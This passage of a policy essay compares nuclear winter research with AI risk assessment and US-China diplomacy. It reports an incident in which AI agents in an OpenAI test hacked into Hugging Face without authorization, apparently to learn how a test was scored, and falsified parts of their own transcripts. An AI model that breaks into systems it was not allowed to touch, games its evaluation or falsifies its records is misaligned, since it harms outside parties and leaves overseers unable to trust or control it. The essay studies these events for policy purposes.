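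None of this came close to hurting a country as badly as a lost harvest would. Extrapolating from a few days of unauthorized hacking to a national catastrophe is a large step, like estimating the smoke from a thousand burning cities by measuring a forest fire. It may be even harder, because soot from a bigger fire still absorbs sunlight, while a more capable model may behave in ways that its predecessors did not, for better or worse. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The investigation itself did not try to estimate the chance of anything worse.

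### Better evidence, with a new problem

Researchers can't test a full nuclear winter or a permanent loss of control over AI, so they have to extrapolate from smaller events. AI researchers have much better ones to work from. Nuclear winter scientists had to infer the effects of burning cities from volcanoes, Martian dust and forest fires. AI researchers can examine the kind of system they worry about, running on the computers where it would cause trouble. They can also often repeat a test with one thing changed, whereas nobody could rerun the 1943 Hamburg firestorm.

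METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The climate modelers never had comparable records of a large fire. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

Another difficulty was that some agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own records. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Nuclear winter research didn't have this problem, because smoke, though hard to measure, doesn't alter the readings. Anyone who wants to persuade a skeptical government with such records will have to show that the agents didn't falsify the important parts.

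Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. Measurements of how much light soot absorbs are as useful now as they were in 1985, but a finding about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later. SCOPE could take three years over its assessment, whereas a joint AI assessment that took as long would describe systems no longer in use.

### "More like nuclear winter than nuclear war"

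Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack do apply nuclear winter to AI, though for a different purpose. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in February 2024, they argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which published the essay, introduced them as security experts.

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack responded that this encouraged people to picture AI as a nuclear attack, sudden and all-or-nothing. They warned that the same way of thinking had led to some of the most dangerous behavior of the arms race. They use "nuclear winter" to mean a disturbance that spreads from one system to another, with complex effects that are hard to predict. Their examples, all already under way, were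 disinformation that makes people distrust each other, social media algorithms that divide them, and fake images and recordings that damage democratic debate.

The comparison fits SCOPE's findings well. SCOPE projected that most deaths would come from failed harvests and disrupted trade, many of them in countries that had not been attacked. The comparison also supports the argument from self-interest up to a point, because disinformation and polarization hurt the societies that build and use AI.

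The comparison with nuclear winter fits less well at the start of the causal chain. A nuclear winter starts with a war, which a leader can decide not to fight. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list build up from millions of separate uses, and no single decision would prevent them. A president who accepted everything in their essay would still not know what to avoid doing. The July attack is closer to nuclear winter in this respect, because it began with a test that OpenAI could have stopped.

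Nuclear winter also had a threshold, at least in Sagan's version. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked nuclear winter researchers whether studies of limited wars, which might stay below the threshold, make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. A joint AI assessment could have a similar effect. If it set a test score below which models were considered safe, companies in both countries would have a reason to build right up to that score, and nobody could be sure that score was the right cutoff.

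### What Washington and Beijing say about losing control

If leaders already believed that their own systems endangered them, a shared assessment would have little to add. Their public statements leave this open.

In the first joint statement, in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed only that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that even this took more than a year to negotiate. He describes the Chinese government as inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risks, and says it also hesitated to separate itself from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

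The Trump administration at first played down the danger. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that it avoided the word "safety" and quotes Vice President Vance as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump himself has been less consistent. After meeting Xi in May 2026, he said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Wong, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, 2026). But when they agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

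By November he was firmer. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control and stifle the technology, Daily Sabah reported. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) described him as opposing stringent regulation in general, not only global rules. His reference to "anything" that would stifle AI supports that broader reading.

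Xi says more about control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he called for AI to remain "always under human control". He wanted laws, warning systems and emergency response systems to keep it there, according to *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (Khaliq, 2026). But in the same part of the speech he urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He was almost certainly thinking of American restrictions on chips. Global Times reported that he repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' approaches as opposites.

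They may be closer than that, because "human control" can mean at least three things. It can mean that officers rather than machines decide when to attack, which is how Bessent described the understanding the leaders reached in Shenzhen. It can mean that the state controls what companies and their products do, which the Chinese government would want even if no AI system ever misbehaved. Or it can mean that a system must not be able to act against its developers. Only the last meaning is relevant to the self-harm argument, and none of these public statements clearly commits either leader to it.

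Official documents give a similar picture. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They left out international declarations to see what each country said to its own people, a sensible precaution given how differently Soviet publishers had treated nuclear winter at home and abroad. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The strong agreement, though, was on matters such as whether users can tell how a system works, which have little to do with catastrophe. They collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since canceled the Biden order that supplied much of the American material.

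Leaders' actions would be better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches, as they were in the 1980s. The clearest new measure is the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on two months after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests a link, but they had decided in May to start a dialogue on AI, so the attack cannot explain the dialogue itself. Trump went from discussing possible guardrails in May to openly opposing them in November, and most of the news about runaway agents came out between those months. His comments were passing remarks to reporters and other leaders, and they don't show what he privately thinks, but a leader alarmed by the incidents would probably have talked differently.

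### When would belief lead to restraint?

A leader who feared losing control of AI might still press on, because the rival might build the same thing. A simple model shows when. Suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to build a powerful system. Each system has a probability $p$ of escaping control, independently of the other, and an escape costs both countries 100 points, whoever built it. A country that builds alone gains 15 points from being ahead, and one that holds back alone loses 15. If both build, neither gets ahead, and the expected loss for each is

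$$100\left[1-(1-p)^2\right].$$

With three values for $p$, each country can expect the following:

| Chance that a system escapes | Neither builds | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +10 | −20 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 17% | 0 | −2 | −32 | −31 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 25% | 0 | −10 | −40 | −44 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

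The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. At 5 percent, both countries build, although both would be better off if neither did. At 25 percent, each has a selfish reason to stop, which is the situation nuclear winter was supposed to create. Between about 15 and 18 percent, each country wants to hold back only if the other does. Here a shared assessment could do something that two private ones could not, because Washington has to believe that the risk is 17 percent and also know that Beijing believes it.

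The bottom row shows how the AI case differs from nuclear winter. A country that holds back alone reduces the chance of a disaster from 44 percent to 25 percent, which is worthwhile but still far from safe, because its rival has strong reasons to keep building. A leader in 1985 who decided against a first strike removed all the danger his own attack would have caused, and the other side had no obvious reason to cause the same disaster by itself.

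A nuclear war also offers nothing that most people would want, whereas AI brings large benefits well before any disaster. If building the system is worth another 30 points to each country in medicine and economic growth, both will build it even at 25 percent, and each will end up 14 points worse off than if neither had built it. Every year of benefits without a disaster would also look like evidence that the warnings were wrong.

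This is the strongest objection to the whole argument, but it treats AI as a single thing that a country either builds or doesn't. Most of the benefits might come from systems that are much easier to control. If those systems provide 25 of the 30 points, the dangerous system adds only 5, and at 25 percent each country again wants to hold back as long as the other does. A shared assessment would therefore be most useful if it identified the few steps that add a lot of danger and little benefit. Leaders would have to give up too much to follow a warning against AI in general.

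The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than it first appears because nuclear winter was an argument against fighting a nuclear war, and leaders who accepted it could keep their weapons, as they did. Building a powerful AI system is more like keeping a nuclear arsenal than firing it, but the danger from AI can begin while the developer is still testing the system.

### A lead as the remedy

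Weinberger and Perle had presented strong nuclear forces as the best protection against nuclear winter. Bessent made a similar argument about AI after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reported him as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier he had told an audience in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

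His argument makes sense for the danger he was describing, but AI poses many risks, and some of them would help one side against the other. A country that has a model capable of hacking into power stations can use it against a rival. If American and Chinese testers measured that ability together, each government would learn how well its own weapons worked. A shared assessment will not persuade two rivals that they have a common interest in preventing a risk that favors one of them.

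But a lead does not protect a country from losing control of its own AI system, and the leading country may well face that problem first. A shared assessment would have to treat this danger separately from the others and make clear that beating the other side does not remove it. A comfortable lead does give a country room to slow down and be careful, but only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, and Trump has said that he wants to preserve American leadership.

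Sullivan gives several reasons why AI is a harder subject for diplomacy than nuclear arms. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell what an algorithm can do. In the United States, competing private companies build the systems, so a president who changed his mind would still have to get them to change course. Sullivan also says that governments basically understood nuclear weapons, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread or transform everything within a few years. Governments did understand the explosions, but he overlooks nuclear winter, which scientists raised 37 years into the nuclear age and whose severity they still dispute.

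Arms control, he writes, dealt mainly with states that threatened each other, while AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. In this respect nuclear winter is a better precedent than arms control. It too was a danger that no enemy intended, which is partly why American and Soviet scientists were able to study it together.

### Whose warning is it?

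An AI warning would meet the same suspicion as Velikhov's briefings in Moscow and the joint study that Perle rejected in Washington. Chinese officials who think Washington uses national security as an excuse to hold China back could easily see American talk of runaway AI as another excuse. American officials could suspect that Xi's calls for international rules were meant to slow the United States down while it is ahead.

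Companies add a commercial motive that was absent in the 1980s. A developer that warns about its own technology may want rules that smaller competitors can't afford, or may be telling customers how powerful its product is. It also owns most of the evidence. As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to publish what it did about the July attack. The outside investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private version contained more than 100.

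The investigators openly acknowledged that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. There is good reason to believe them on the main facts, because those facts embarrassed the company that let them in. A warning is more credible when it goes against the interests of the person who gives it. Livermore's early estimate of severe cooling deserved attention for the same reason.

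A joint assessment could persuade rival leaders by having scientists sign findings about their own country's systems. Chinese leaders would give more weight to findings about American systems if American scientists had signed them, and a Chinese laboratory's account of its own agents escaping would do more to convince American leaders than American complaints about Chinese models. So far the exchange has been one-sided. The METR investigators came from American organizations and studied an American company, so a Chinese reader can take their report as proof that American companies are careless without learning anything about Chinese ones.

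Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposes that the two governments set up a committee of officials and outside experts. The committee would agree on indicators of how dangerous particular models are, test for behavior such as seeking power or acting against people, and give scientists a safe way to report warning signs. The reporting is more promising than the indicators and tests, because nobody can yet turn test results into a level of existential risk.

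### Claims that will change

Nuclear winter lost much of its credibility through revisions, and claims about AI are already changing too. In OpenAI's first account of the July attack, relayed by The Decoder, the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. A month later, METR and Redwood found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR and Redwood had themselves mistaken one agent's name for a stage in the agents' project, and discovered the mistake only on their third visit.

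Neither correction changes the fact that hundreds of agents attacked a company they should have left alone. But a skeptic could still quote the first version against the second to argue that the whole story was exaggerated. The best protection is to separate what happened, why it happened and what it means for more powerful systems, because new evidence will probably change these to very different degrees. The account of what happened should change little, the explanation will likely need revision, and the implications are mostly judgment.

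Estimates of the chance of extinction are the most open to attack. Wong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent within three decades. That figure is one respected researcher's opinion, not the result of a model or experiment that American and Chinese teams could check. If a joint assessment opened with a number like that, any later change to it would look like a retreat, as changes to Sagan's temperature estimates did.

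Records of actual incidents would be harder to dispute. METR wants companies to log cases of misbehaving agents systematically and have independent researchers investigate what in the training or setting led to the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. If Chinese companies kept similar logs, Chinese and American scientists could compare how often agents escape, what they do next and which precautions stop them. A list of incidents in their own country might affect Chinese or American leaders much as Chernobyl affected Soviet leaders.
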